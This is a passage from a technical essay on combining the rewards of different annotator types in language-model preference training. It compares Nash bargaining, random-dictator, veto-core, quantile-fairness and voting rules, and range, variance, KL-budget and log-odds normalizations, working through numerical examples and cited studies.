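**The reference policy** is a real model whose type values the developer can measure, and it is what users would get without preference training. However, its biases carry over into the bargaining outcome. In the third row of the table, the reference policy already favours type 1, and the Nash policy improves on it for both types but leaves type 2 with only 0.42 or 0.37.

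Training normally starts from the reference policy, where every gain is zero and the gradient weights w_u / (V_u − d_u) are undefined. Negative gains are also a problem, because the product of two losses is positive. A developer can first raise the smallest gain until all are positive, or set the disagreement points slightly lower. There may also be no policy that improves on the reference for every type, which leaves the rule with no candidates. For example, if the reference policy were "half A, half B", any change would hurt one type or the other.

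Another way to avoid the zero gains is to bargain over each training step instead of the finished policy. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes such a method for language models with several rewards. The disagreement point is to leave the model's parameters unchanged, and each reward's weight is the inverse of its estimated gain from the step, within fixed limits. Constants added to a reward have no effect, because they don't change its gradient. But a series of steps chosen this way doesn't maximize any fixed product of final gains, so the result can depend on where training began.

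The **random dictator** policy picks type u with probability w_u and gives that type's favourite answer. With size weights, it gives A 75% of the time and C 25%, so the types get values of 1.5 and 0.5. Before bargaining starts, each type gets at least a fraction w_u of the distance from its worst value to its best, and the Nash policy can only add to that. The definition requires every type to have a single favourite. Training that starts from the reference policy may also begin with negative gains.

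If A and C were the only answers, the Nash policy measured from each type's worst value would be the same as the random dictator. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this for any two options on which two parties disagree. With no compromise available, the Nash policy divides the probability between the answers according to the types' weights.

*Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) uses a random default differently, as a common measure as well as a fallback. Two bargainers compare how likely each would be to do worse under the default.

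### Reusing policies already trained for each type

Developers comparing several disagreement points or welfare functions would rather not train a new model for each. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) turns welfare maximization into a series of weighted-sum problems. It covers the isoelastic family for p up to 1 and defines a target set of all the lists of values whose welfare is at least c. In each round, the algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, averages its values with those from earlier rounds, and finds the point in the target set nearest to that average. The direction from the average to that point gives the next weights.

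In the practical version, the developer first trains one policy for each reward. The weighted geometric mean described earlier then gives an approximate solution to each round without further training. The experiments used seven rounds and estimated the values from 100 samples.

Xiong and Singh tested the open language model Llama 2-7B with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour rather than rewards learned from annotator types. At p = 0.5 and with equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, their method came within 0.015 of the target set, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two methods based on weighted sums. On harmlessness and humour the advantage was smaller, and one of the weighted-sum methods came slightly closer at one setting. The lower of the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards was 0.034 with their method and −0.135 with MaxMin-RLHF, but on harmlessness and humour MaxMin-RLHF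 had the higher minimum, 1.146 against 1.097. They did not test p = 0, the Nash case.

Their theory also has to fix the missing constant, which it does by assuming that every reward averages C under some known base policy. If that is the reference policy, the zero point lies C below what each type already gets, so C has the same effect as a cushion under the reference policy. If the level c is higher than any policy can reach, the algorithm searches for the attainable values nearest to the target set, so the result depends on each reward's unit. Subtracting the KL penalty from each value before combining them, as Xiong and Singh do, also makes the result depend on the units, because rescaling one reward doesn't rescale the penalty.

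### Prompts taken separately or together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the Nash rule's result can depend on whether decisions are made separately or together, which has some force for models that answer many prompts. One of their examples can be adapted to two prompts with two answers each, where two annotator types disagree on both prompts. Type 1 gains 19 from getting its way on the first prompt and 1 on the second, while type 2 gains 1 on the first and 19 on the second. If the developer applies the Nash rule to each prompt separately, with equal weights and the worst value as the disagreement point, the model tosses a coin both times and each type gains a total of 10 on average. If the developer applies the rule to both prompts together, each type gets its way on the prompt it cares about more and gains 19.

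Averaging over all prompts before multiplying captures such trades, but makes the outcome depend on which prompts are in the training set. A utilitarian sum on a fixed common scale gives the same answers whether or not rewards are averaged over prompts first. This is one reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a normalized weighted sum to the Nash product for moral uncertainty.

### Curved rewards

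The Nash solution ignores the shift and scale of a type's rewards, but it still depends on their shape. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of two agents dividing a pie, where one values a share x at x and the other values its share at the square root of its size. The Nash solution gives the first agent two thirds of the pie. If both valued their shares in proportion to size, each would get half. Multiplying the second agent's utility by any positive factor doesn't change the division, but the square root reduces its share from half to a third.

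We can infer this curvature from comparisons only if the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes how reward gaps affect choices. If it doesn't, the fitted rewards can rank answers correctly while making some gaps too large and others too small. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* addresses this problem with a mediator that knows only the direction in which each agent most wants to move the decision. Its solution stays the same under distortions that would change both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

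## Proportional and ranking-based rules

The Nash product doesn't require a common unit of reward, but someone still has to choose each type's disagreement point. In *Policy Aggregation* (2024), Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia argue that the shift and scale of each type's reward are arbitrary, so a developer should use only the types' rankings of the policies and combine them with rules from voting theory.

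Many of these rules give a group influence in proportion to its size, but "proportional" has two meanings. A type with a quarter of the annotators could have a quarter of the power over which policy the developer chooses, or the model could give that type's favourite answer a quarter of the time. In the running example, the two meanings lead to different policies, and one of those policies gives both types less reward than they could get.

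### Rank as a share of the policy space

In principle, each type could rank every policy that gives one fixed answer per prompt, and any voting rule could combine the rankings. But with ten possible answers to each of 100 prompts, there are 10^100 such policies. Alamdari and colleagues also allow mixed policies, and they measure sets of policies instead of counting the policies in them.

They study systems that move through a series of situations and choose an action in each. A policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each situation. The attainable lists form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or cube, usually in many dimensions. A policy's rank for a type is the fraction of the polytope's volume containing policies the type likes less. This is the chance that the type prefers the policy to one drawn uniformly at random from the polytope.

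With one prompt and three answers, the polytope is a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at its corners. "Always B" ranks at 70% for type 1 and 60% for type 2. These ranks match B's position between each type's worst and best answers, since 1.4 is 70% of the way from 0 to 2 and 1.2 is 60% of the way. Shifting or rescaling a type's rewards doesn't change the ranks, but they do keep some information about how strong a type's preferences are. If type 1 valued B at 1.8 instead of 1.4, "always B" would rank at 90%.

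### Power to veto

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that x% of voters should be able to veto x% of the options. Suppose a group makes up a share s of all annotators, and its members all prefer some set of policies to the policy π. The group blocks π if that set fills more than 1 − s of the volume of the policy space. The policies that no group blocks make up the proportional veto core. For continuous spaces, the definition adds a small tolerance ε, so a group needs a set slightly larger than 1 − s to block a policy. This guarantees that the core is never empty. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), researchers have applied the idea to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

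In the running example, type 1 has 75% of the annotators, so it blocks any policy below the 75th percentile in its ranking. Type 2 blocks any policy below the 25th percentile in its own ranking. All annotators together block any Pareto-dominated policy. Ignoring ε, the core therefore consists of the mixes of A and B that give B between 65% and 91% of the probability. Type 2 blocks "always A" and type 1 blocks "always B". Across the core, type 1 gets between 1.45 and 1.61 and type 2 gets between 0.77 and 1.10. The core includes the size-weighted Nash policy, which gives them 1.5 and 1.0.

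To find a policy in the core, Alamdari and colleagues let the n annotators take turns removing policies. Each removes the remaining policies they like least, up to nearly 1/n of the original volume, and the developer then picks the policy with the highest total value from those left. The volume left is so small that the order of the turns affects the result, and annotators benefit from going late because the other side has already made its removals. If type 2's annotators all go first, the procedure ends near 65% B, and if they all go last, it ends near 91% B.

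A developer can also adjust how strongly the vetoes protect minorities. *Regularizing the Veto Core* describes a family of rules that runs from the proportional core to one based on first choices. Rules closer to the first-choice end protect minorities less and give the majority more power.

### Quantile fairness

The second fairness rule in *Policy Aggregation* does not weight types by size. A policy is q-quantile fair if every type ranks it at or above the q quantile of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy meeting this standard for q = 1/e, about 37%, always exists, regardless of the number of types or their preferences.

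The proof uses the polytope's centre of mass. For each type, a flat surface through any given policy separates better policies from worse ones. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Every type therefore prefers the policy at the centre to at least 1/e of all policies. With one prompt and m answers, the bound rises to ((m − 1)/m)^(m−1), or 44% for three answers. No higher guarantee is possible when there are m types and each cares only about a different answer.

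The centre does not depend on anyone's preferences. In the running example, it is the equal mix of A, B and C. This mix ranks at 46% for type 1 and 47% for type 2, and "always B" is better for both. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the highest q that some policy achieves. For a given q, each type's requirement is a minimum value, so a linear program can check whether any policy meets all the requirements.

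In the example, the search ends at 95% B and 5% C, which ranks at 64% for both types and gives them values of 1.33 and 1.24. This max-quantile rule is the max-min rule applied to ranks. Adding 3 to type 2's rewards or doubling them changed the ordinary max-min choice, but does not change the max-quantile choice.

### Borda and approval voting

A policy's Borda score in this setting is the sum of its ranks. With equal weights, "always B" wins with 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, while "always A" and "always C" each score 1. With size weights, "always A" wins with 0.75 to 0.675 for "always B". Type 2 then gets its worst answer every time, as it did under the utilitarian sum, so replacing rewards with ranks doesn't by itself protect a minority.

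Under approval voting, an annotator approves every policy that ranks above a chosen threshold, and the policy with the most approvals wins. With a threshold of up to 1/e, there is always some policy that every annotator approves. Above 7/8, finding the winner is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. If annotators approve only their very favourite policies, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a policy with much more than 1/√n of the maximum number of approvals from n annotators, unless P = NP.

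The proof turns a network into a voting problem. Each point becomes a voter, and each link becomes a decision on which the two voters it joins want opposite outcomes. Finding the largest set of voters who can all have their favourite policy then means finding the largest set of points with no links between them, which is known to be hard. Nobody has established how hard the Borda version is.

These results matter less for a few annotator types than for thousands of individual voters. With five types, there are only 32 possible sets of approving types, and a developer can check each one with a linear program. For larger cases, Alamdari and colleagues use standard optimization software, which took under ten minutes per rule in their experiments once they had estimated the ranks.

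### The warehouse experiment

The test simulates an inspector responsible for five warehouses. Each warehouse is in a normal, risky or incident state, and an unvisited one gets worse with a probability between 50% and 80% at each step. The inspector can visit at most one warehouse per step, which returns it to normal. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses and receives a penalty when the inspector doesn't attend to an incident at one of them.

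To give people different reward scales, the experiment multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of people. With ten people, one could report penalties 40 times as large as another's. Ranks were estimated from 500,000 random policies, and everyone's results were then rescaled from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The table gives averages over ten simulated cases. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the results, so higher is better.

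| Rule | Gini, 5 people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini, 10 people with random sets | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, 80% threshold | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, 90% threshold | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

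The max-quantile rule has the lowest inequality in both settings, and the utilitarian rule gives almost no weight to one person. But the researchers scrambled the reward scales before applying the sum and the minimum, then judged the results on a common scale. The experiment therefore confirms that those two rules are vulnerable to arbitrary scales, without testing them on the normalized rewards that a careful developer would use.

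### A share of the answers

Under the second meaning of proportional, each type gets a share of the model's answers. The simplest such rule is the random dictator, introduced earlier as a possible disagreement point. In the running example, it answers A 75% of the time and C 25% of the time, which gives type 1 a value of 1.5 and type 2 a value of 0.5. The size-weighted Nash policy also gives type 1 a value of 1.5, but it gives type 2 a value of 1 because it uses the compromise answer, B. The random dictator never answers B because B is neither type's favourite.

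One argument for the rule is stability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers that split the annotators almost evenly. Without a KL penalty, both standard RLHF and NLHF always give the slightly more popular answer, so a tiny shift in opinion switches the model entirely to the other answer. A model that answers in proportion to support would barely change. Halpern and colleagues add that, in creative work, sampling from a mixture of policies keeps a model from repeating the same few high-reward answers.

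The random dictator also gives nobody a reason to lie. A type's report affects only the share of answers that type controls, so each type does best by reporting truthfully. The Borda count lacks this property, as an example from Kim and colleagues shows. Suppose 30% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, 45% rank them Y, X, Z, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. With two points for a first place and one for a second, X wins with 1.3 points per person to Y's 1.2. If the second group instead reports Y, Z, X, X falls to 0.85 and Y wins.

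Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the random dictator's average effect on every person, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer needn't store a model for each person and pick one at random. They also find that pooling can have a similar effect if, as in their setting, the model chooses between two answers with the probability that the pooled reward model predicts, instead of maximizing the reward. Averaged over prompts, the model then affects everyone as if a randomly drawn annotator had answered each prompt. Optimizing the model more strongly for the pooled reward destroys this proportionality.

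### Estimating the shares from pooled comparisons

A developer who has already separated the types can identify each type's favourite answer, but pooled comparisons don't contain this information. Suppose half the people in one town rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second town, half rank them B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. Every answer wins half its comparisons in both towns, but A is the favourite of half the people in the first town and of nobody in the second.

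Kim and colleagues get around this with an upper limit on the share of the population whose favourite is a given answer y. Everyone in this group chooses y over any rival, so the group's share cannot exceed y's lowest win rate against any single rival. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to its lowest win rate.

If everybody in the running example chose without error, the lowest win rates would be 75% for A, 25% for B and 25% for C. Dividing by their total of 125% gives a policy of 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. A and C each get 80% of the probability that the random dictator would give them, while B gets 20% although it is nobody's favourite. The values are 1.48 for type 1 and 0.64 for type 2. Type 2 does a little better than under the random dictator, but many mixes of A and B would be better for both types. Kim and colleagues prove a form of Pareto efficiency, but it requires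 only that an answer everyone ranks above another gets at least as much probability as the other.

Random errors in people's choices bring the policy's probabilities even closer together. If annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the same method gives A a probability of 41%, B 35% and C 24%.

The method's guarantees are modest but hold without knowing the types. A group with a share w of the population cannot raise the probability of its favourite answer above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. When only two answers are anyone's first choice and everyone prefers both to all the others, the method gives each exactly its proper share. However, no method that uses only pairwise win rates for m answers can guarantee every answer more than 2/m of its proper share. A proportional method also cannot always choose an answer that beats every rival by majority vote, because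 groups that prefer other answers would then get nothing.

Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves the policy gradually towards majority winners. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's recommendations beat randomly chosen films 78% of the time but gave zero probability to some films that were people's first choices. The fully proportional version won 60% of the time but gave every film at least 49% of its proper share. A further test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on simulated preferences among ten colours. The proportional method gave every colour at least 9% of its proper share, compared with a minimum of zero under DPO, but the win rate over the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On ordinary prompts, with groups that disagreed about how expert an answer should be, the corresponding minimum was 14% for the proportional method and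 13% for DPO.

### Near-duplicates and the choice of yardstick

A policy's rank depends on what counts as an option. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of A that both types value exactly as they value A. Policies that type 1 likes now take up more of the volume, so "always B" falls from 70% to 49% in type 1's ranking and rises from 60% to 84% in type 2's. The max-quantile rule therefore switches to 22% A and 78% B, which raises type 1's rank but cuts type 2's value from 1.24 to 0.93. Adding the paraphrase would not affect the sum, the minimum or the Nash product with fixed disagreement points.

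A Borda count over single answers has the same weakness. With size weights, it picks A in the running example. But if we add three copies of B, each of which everyone considers slightly worse than the one before, B wins because it now earns points for ranking above its copies.

Language models often produce paraphrases, so this problem arises in practice. For pooled reward models, Halpern and colleagues describe weighting each answer by the share of the answer space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies then split one weight between them. This works if people's choices change gradually as answers change, so that near-copies win about half their comparisons with each other. It also requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and different measures can give different weights.

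Volume has another problem when the options include everything a language model could write. Most possible strings are gibberish, so a random mixed policy would almost always produce gibberish. "Always A", "always B" and "always C" would then all rank near 100% for both types, and a guarantee of 37% would mean very little.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) replaces volume with a probability distribution over answers, such as a language model's. A group can block an answer if the answers it likes better have a large enough total probability. Gibberish hardly counts, and paraphrases matter only if they change how often the model expresses the underlying idea. If a model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, even a small minority can block the insult.

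However, the distribution can decide the outcome. If the reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, type 1 can block B, because A alone has more than 25% of the probability. Only A is then in the core. If the reference policy gives B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each, type 1 can no longer block B, but type 2 can block A. Only B is then in the core. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the distribution broadly acceptable, and suggest using a fairly neutral model or one that writes from the perspective of a randomly drawn voter. Choosing the distribution is like choosing a disagreement point for the Nash product.

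### Sampling instead of measuring volume

Alamdari and colleagues say that their methods need further advances to scale beyond thousands of people, situations and actions, and a language model requires far more than that. The developer can work from samples if a distribution replaces volume. The algorithm of Chooi and colleagues draws a batch of answers from the model, picks a random voter, deletes that voter's least favourite answer and repeats until one answer remains.

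The number of samples depends on the tolerance ε and the allowed chance of failure, but not on the number of voters. The formula requires about 10,800 answers for a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. No person could pick the worst of 10,800 answers, but a developer with a reward model for each type can score them all automatically. The procedure selects an answer to only one prompt, so the developer would still have to repeat it for many prompts and train the model on the results.

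Far fewer samples were enough in their simulations, where a language model played 100 voters with different backgrounds and wrote 100 political statements. The voting rules used only 20 voters and 20 statements at a time. The researchers then measured the smallest tolerance at which the winning statement entered the core for the full population. On abortion, it averaged 0.0008 for a veto-based rule, 0.0075 for Borda and 0.0865 for plurality voting, which counts only first choices. Plurality voting did worse than choosing a statement at random, which scored 0.0609.

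### Ignoring how much each side cares

None of these rules would change its result if type 2's reward gaps were really ten times as large as type 1's. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the random dictator can therefore achieve an arbitrarily small share of the attainable total welfare. This can happen when a small group cares intensely about something and almost everyone else leans slightly the other way, because the rule then nearly always follows the majority.

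They didn't find this pattern in four sets of real judgements, about kidney allocation, food donations, language-model answers and driverless-car dilemmas. The random dictator lost only a limited part of the best possible total on each set. In the kidney and food data, people differed much more in how strongly they felt than in what they wanted. But in the language-model data, which came from 2,387 annotators, the random dictator, the utilitarian rule and pooled training each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

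Defenders of ranking-based rules reply that comparisons never revealed how strongly one type feels relative to another, so ignoring intensity discards only an assumption about it. They also argue that counting intensity rewards people who exaggerate. This second argument supports the random dictator more than the volume-based rules, because Alamdari and colleagues expect that people could manipulate those rules too. They think manipulation would be hard in practice, since a person would have to behave in a way that misleads the reward model in just the right direction.

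Chooi and colleagues offer a way to account for how strongly people feel. The developer can make each answer's probability proportional to the total utility people get from it, so that blocking a widely valued answer takes a larger group. But the developer must first scale everyone's utilities to add up to the same total, which is itself a way of comparing one person's rewards with another's.

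## Can the types' rewards be put on a common scale?

Scaling everyone's utilities to the same total is one example of a normalization, a convention that fixes each type's shift and scale. People disagree about whether any such convention is good enough. Supporters of the utilitarian sum need one that provides a common unit, and supporters of the max-min rule need one that provides a common zero as well. Defenders of the Nash product and of ranking-based rules prefer a rule that doesn't need a common unit. Amartya Sen (1970) supported the sceptics by pointing out that one can set everyone's worst option to 0 and then set either their best option or their total over all options to 1. Both conventions treat people symmetrically, but they give different results. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply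 that some conventions are still fairer than others.

### Range: the same best and worst for everyone

Range normalization replaces each type's reward with

(r_u(y) − min r_u) / (max r_u − min r_u),

so that its worst answer scores 0 and its best scores 1. Getting your favourite instead of your worst answer then counts the same whoever you are. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, applied to preferences over lotteries, lead to exactly one rule, which adds up utilities scaled this way. Alamdari and colleagues give the same formula for policies, using the lowest and highest type value that any policy can reach.

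In the running example, the normalized rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.7 and 0 for type 1 and 0, 0.6 and 1 for type 2. With equal weights, B wins with a sum of 1.3, against 1 for each of the others. Adding an answer D that is worth 0 to type 1 and −6 to type 2 leaves type 1's scores unchanged but widens type 2's range from 2 to 8, so type 2's scores for A, B and C become 0.75, 0.9 and 1. The sums are now 1.75 for A and 1.6 for B, so the rule switches to A because of an answer that neither type wants and no sensible policy would give. The switch happens whenever type 2's reward for D is below −2.

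Max-min's choice on the normalized values also changes, from 91% B and 9% C to 44% A and 56% B, which cuts type 2's value on the original scale from 1.27 to 0.67. Type 2 loses under both rules because it strongly dislikes an outcome that would never have happened.

Dhillon and Mertens accept that irrelevant options can affect the scale. They quote an argument that preferences alone can show how strongly someone prefers one option to another only if we compare both with other options. The effect is also limited, because a new answer changes a type's scale only if that type rates it above its current best or below its current worst, so adding paraphrases does no harm.

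Range normalization can also exaggerate the preferences of a type that hardly cares. The type from the earlier discussion of max-min values A and B at 0.5 and C at 0.6. It makes almost no difference in the plain sum, where B beats C by 3.1 to 2.6. Range normalization turns its rewards into 0, 0 and 1, and C then beats B by 2 to 1.3. If the type is really indifferent and the gap of 0.1 is estimation error, range normalization has magnified noise. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) cites an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a rich and a poor person face small gambles over a dollar. Range normalization treats the dollar as equally important to both.

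Fleurbaey and Zuber report that advocates of the method treat people's best options as equivalent for the sake of fairness, and never meant to claim that those options feel equally good. The economists Karni and Weymark likewise defend the 0-to-1 scale as a normative assumption, and don't claim it is the only way to measure strength of preference.

### Variance: equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord developed their proposal mainly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they expect it to apply to people's utilities too. They want theories with equal credence to have equal influence, or "equal say". Range normalization fails this test in one of their examples. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying.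 A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad for the absolutist as ten billion lives of agony are for the utilitarian, so Sophie should not lie, even though she has only 1% confidence in the theory that forbids it.

The absolutist theory gains influence because it puts every option in one of two categories. The same can happen with annotators. Suppose one type finds five of ten answers acceptable and five unacceptable, while a second type loves one answer, hates one, and is lukewarm about the other eight. After normalization, both types' scores have the same range, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first type and 0.22 for the second. The second type is indifferent between the answers in most of the pairs that the first type distinguishes, so it has no influence on how those pairs are ranked.

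Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation instead:

(r_u(y) − mean of r_u) / (standard deviation of r_u).

The geometric argument for equalizing variance starts with a type that is indifferent between all answers and so doesn't affect how the sum ranks them. If we plot each reward function as a point, with one coordinate per answer, the indifferent functions form a straight line. We can then measure a type's influence by the distance of its reward function from that line. With Euclidean distance and equally weighted answers, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the type's rewards, so giving every type equal influence means giving their rewards the same variance.

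However, other measures of distance lead to other normalizations. Adding the absolute differences leads to scaling by the average distance from the median, and taking the largest difference leads to scaling by the range. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge that Euclidean distance isn't obviously correct. They tentatively prefer variance, partly because a separate argument also supports it.

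Variance normalization doesn't remove the problem of D. If D counts as much as each of the other answers, type 2's standard deviation rises from 0.82 to 3.14. Moving from A to B then lowers type 1's reward by 0.68 normalized units and raises type 2's by only 0.38, so A wins. But if D has a probability of 1%, B still wins, and A wins only once D's probability reaches about 5%. A rare answer therefore has a limited effect on the variance, although it can set the range by itself. Normalizing by variance also requires someone to decide how probable each answer is.

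### Scales based on the reference policy

The reference policy offers a natural set of probabilities. The simplest use of it is centring, which subtracts the type's average reward under that policy for the same prompt:

r_u(x, y) − average of r_u(x, y') over the answers π_ref gives to x.

This centring removes the unknown constants for each prompt and type, and it measures everyone's gain from the model they already have. It sets only the zero of each type's scale, so it doesn't change which policy maximises a weighted sum, but it can change the max-min policy. If the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, max-min on the centred rewards gives 94% B and 6% C. If the reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, max-min gives 68% A and 32% B. Type 2 is badly served by this second reference policy, and max-min on the centred rewards counts only its gain from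 that low starting point.

A developer can fix the unit too by dividing a type's gain by the gain from its own best policy, π_u:

(V_u(π) − V_u(π_ref)) / (V_u(π_u) − V_u(π_ref)).

A score of 1 means that the type got the highest reward it could have received. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution equalizes such fractions, while a normalized sum adds them. Kalai-Smorodinsky counts only gains that leave no type below the disagreement point.

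When the reference policy already favours one type, this scale perversely gives that type more weight. With the policy that gives A 80% of the time, type 1 has a value of 1.74 and can gain only 0.26 more, while type 2 can gain 1.68. Dividing each type's reward by its possible gain makes a unit of type 1's reward count 6.5 times as much as a unit of type 2's.

Even an unbiased reference policy can produce unequal treatment. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes a similar method, which sets each person's mean reward to 0 and their maximum to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object that this favours people who are content with most options but detest a few, because their best option is close to their average and the scaling stretches their rewards more. Someone who finds most options poor but loves a few gets less weight, even if their rewards are the exact mirror image of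 the first group's.

Equal KL budgets use the same policy in another way. For each type, the developer chooses a scale s_u so that training on that type alone would move the model a fixed distance κ from the reference policy:

KL(π_u ‖ π_ref) = κ, where π_u(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(s_u · r_u(y)/β).

Every type then has the same power to change the model's behaviour. In the running example with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the original rewards give nearly equal divergences, 0.22 for type 1 and 0.24 for type 2. Doubling type 2's rewards would raise its divergence to 0.57, but rescaling them to meet the budget would undo the doubling.

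For small budgets, the divergence is roughly s_u² times the variance of r_u under the reference policy, divided by 2β², so equal budgets amount to variance normalization. With larger budgets the two methods differ, because a type's own policy soon stops giving the answers that type hates, and lowering their rewards further then has no effect on the divergence. But a large budget may be impossible to reach. If the reference policy gives A 80% of the time, even "always A" has a divergence of only 0.22, so no finite scale for type 1 would reach a budget of 0.5.

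### Leaving rewards in log-odds

A developer can also keep the fitted rewards as they are, so that equal win rates count as equal gains, whoever the annotators are. This resembles the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 proposal to treat the smallest difference a person can notice as having the same value for everyone. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that his proposal assumes people's perceptions are comparable, which remains controversial.

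Log-odds have an advantage over the other scales because adding D doesn't change the difference between A and B, and a type that hardly cares keeps its small weight. But win rates measure how reliably people notice a difference, which can have little to do with how much it matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements that almost everybody would choose: correcting an obvious spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. The Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements about the same reward gap.

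The table shows which answer has the highest equally weighted sum under each scale. The reference policy gives A, B and C equal probabilities, and it gives D either that same probability or 1%.

| Scale | Original | Type 2 doubled | D as common as the rest | D at 1% | Nearly indifferent type added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | B | C | B | B | B |
| Range | B | B | A | A | C |
| Variance, or small equal KL budgets | B | B | A | B | C |
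| Gain over reference, divided by own best gain | B | B | A | B | C |

Log-odds are the only convention that handles D and the nearly indifferent type, but also the only one that fails when type 2's annotators choose more consistently. This tradeoff is hard to avoid, because any convention that cancels a type's scale has to estimate that scale from the type's other rewards, and so cannot also preserve the difference between caring a lot and caring a little.

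Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the log-odds but bend them around a baseline answer. Their method replaces each reward with

log σ(r_u(y) − r_u(y_ref)),

where y_ref is an answer that counts as good enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r_u(y) − r_u(y_ref)) is the probability that someone prefers y to the baseline. Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities. If the judgements are independent, the sum therefore measures the chance that y passes every test at once. Wang and colleagues applied this to properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For annotator types, it would be the chance that one random member of each type prefers y to the baseline.

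The transformed reward is almost a straight line below the baseline and flattens out above it. In an example from the paper, one answer beats the baseline 90% of the time on each of two properties, and another does so 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other, so their summed log-odds are equal. After the transformation, the trained model gives the balanced answer about 1.8 times as often as the other, if the reference policy gives both equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformation improved results at every strength of the KL penalty tested.

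When the method is applied to types, the result depends on the baseline. In the running example with size weights, the transformed sum picks A if each type's baseline is its favourite answer, and B if each type's baseline is its least favourite. Wang and colleagues used a canned refusal as the baseline for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, an estimate of the reward that 85% of the reference model's answers fall below. They present the baseline as a setting to tune, not as a fact about what people find acceptable. The method also doesn't change the unit of each type's rewards, so an answer that falls below a type's baseline still gets a larger penalty if that type's annotators choose more consistently.

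### Which prompts and which answers

Each of these scales except log-odds depends on a collection of prompts and answers, and for language models there are several to choose from. The range over everything a model could write depends mostly on gibberish and abuse. Annotators rarely see such text, so the reward models' estimates of how bad each type would find it are extrapolated from other text. The estimates are better for answers in the comparison data, but the selection of those answers depends on the models and filters used to produce the dataset. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of variants of an answer in such a sample often reflects how the sample was collected as much as what people prefer. Extra paraphrases of an answer change the variance of the rewards but not their range.

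Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish narrow normalization, which sets a separate scale for each decision, from broad normalization, which uses one scale for all of them. Narrow normalization removes any difference in stakes. In the earlier example with two prompts, type 1 could gain 19 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and type 2 the reverse. Setting each type's range to 1 on each prompt produces a tie on both. Setting each type's average range to 1 across the two prompts gives each type its preferred outcome on the prompt where it has more at stake.

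Narrow normalization can also produce a cycle of pairwise choices. When only two answers are on offer, the normalized rewards of every type that isn't indifferent differ by exactly 1, so the equally weighted sum favors the answer that more types prefer. With three types that rank the answers X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, the rule picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, normalizes rewards in a similarly narrow way. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using GRPO to train one model on several document-reading tasks, and treats this normalization as a way to keep the tasks comparable. If a developer normalized each type's reward like this before adding them up, intensity could disappear altogether.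 Suppose a group of samples contains only A and B. Moving from A to B lowers type 1's reward by 0.6 and raises type 2's by 1.2, but after division by the standard deviation the two changes are the same size. Normalizing only once, after combining the rewards, would preserve the types' relative weights on each prompt.

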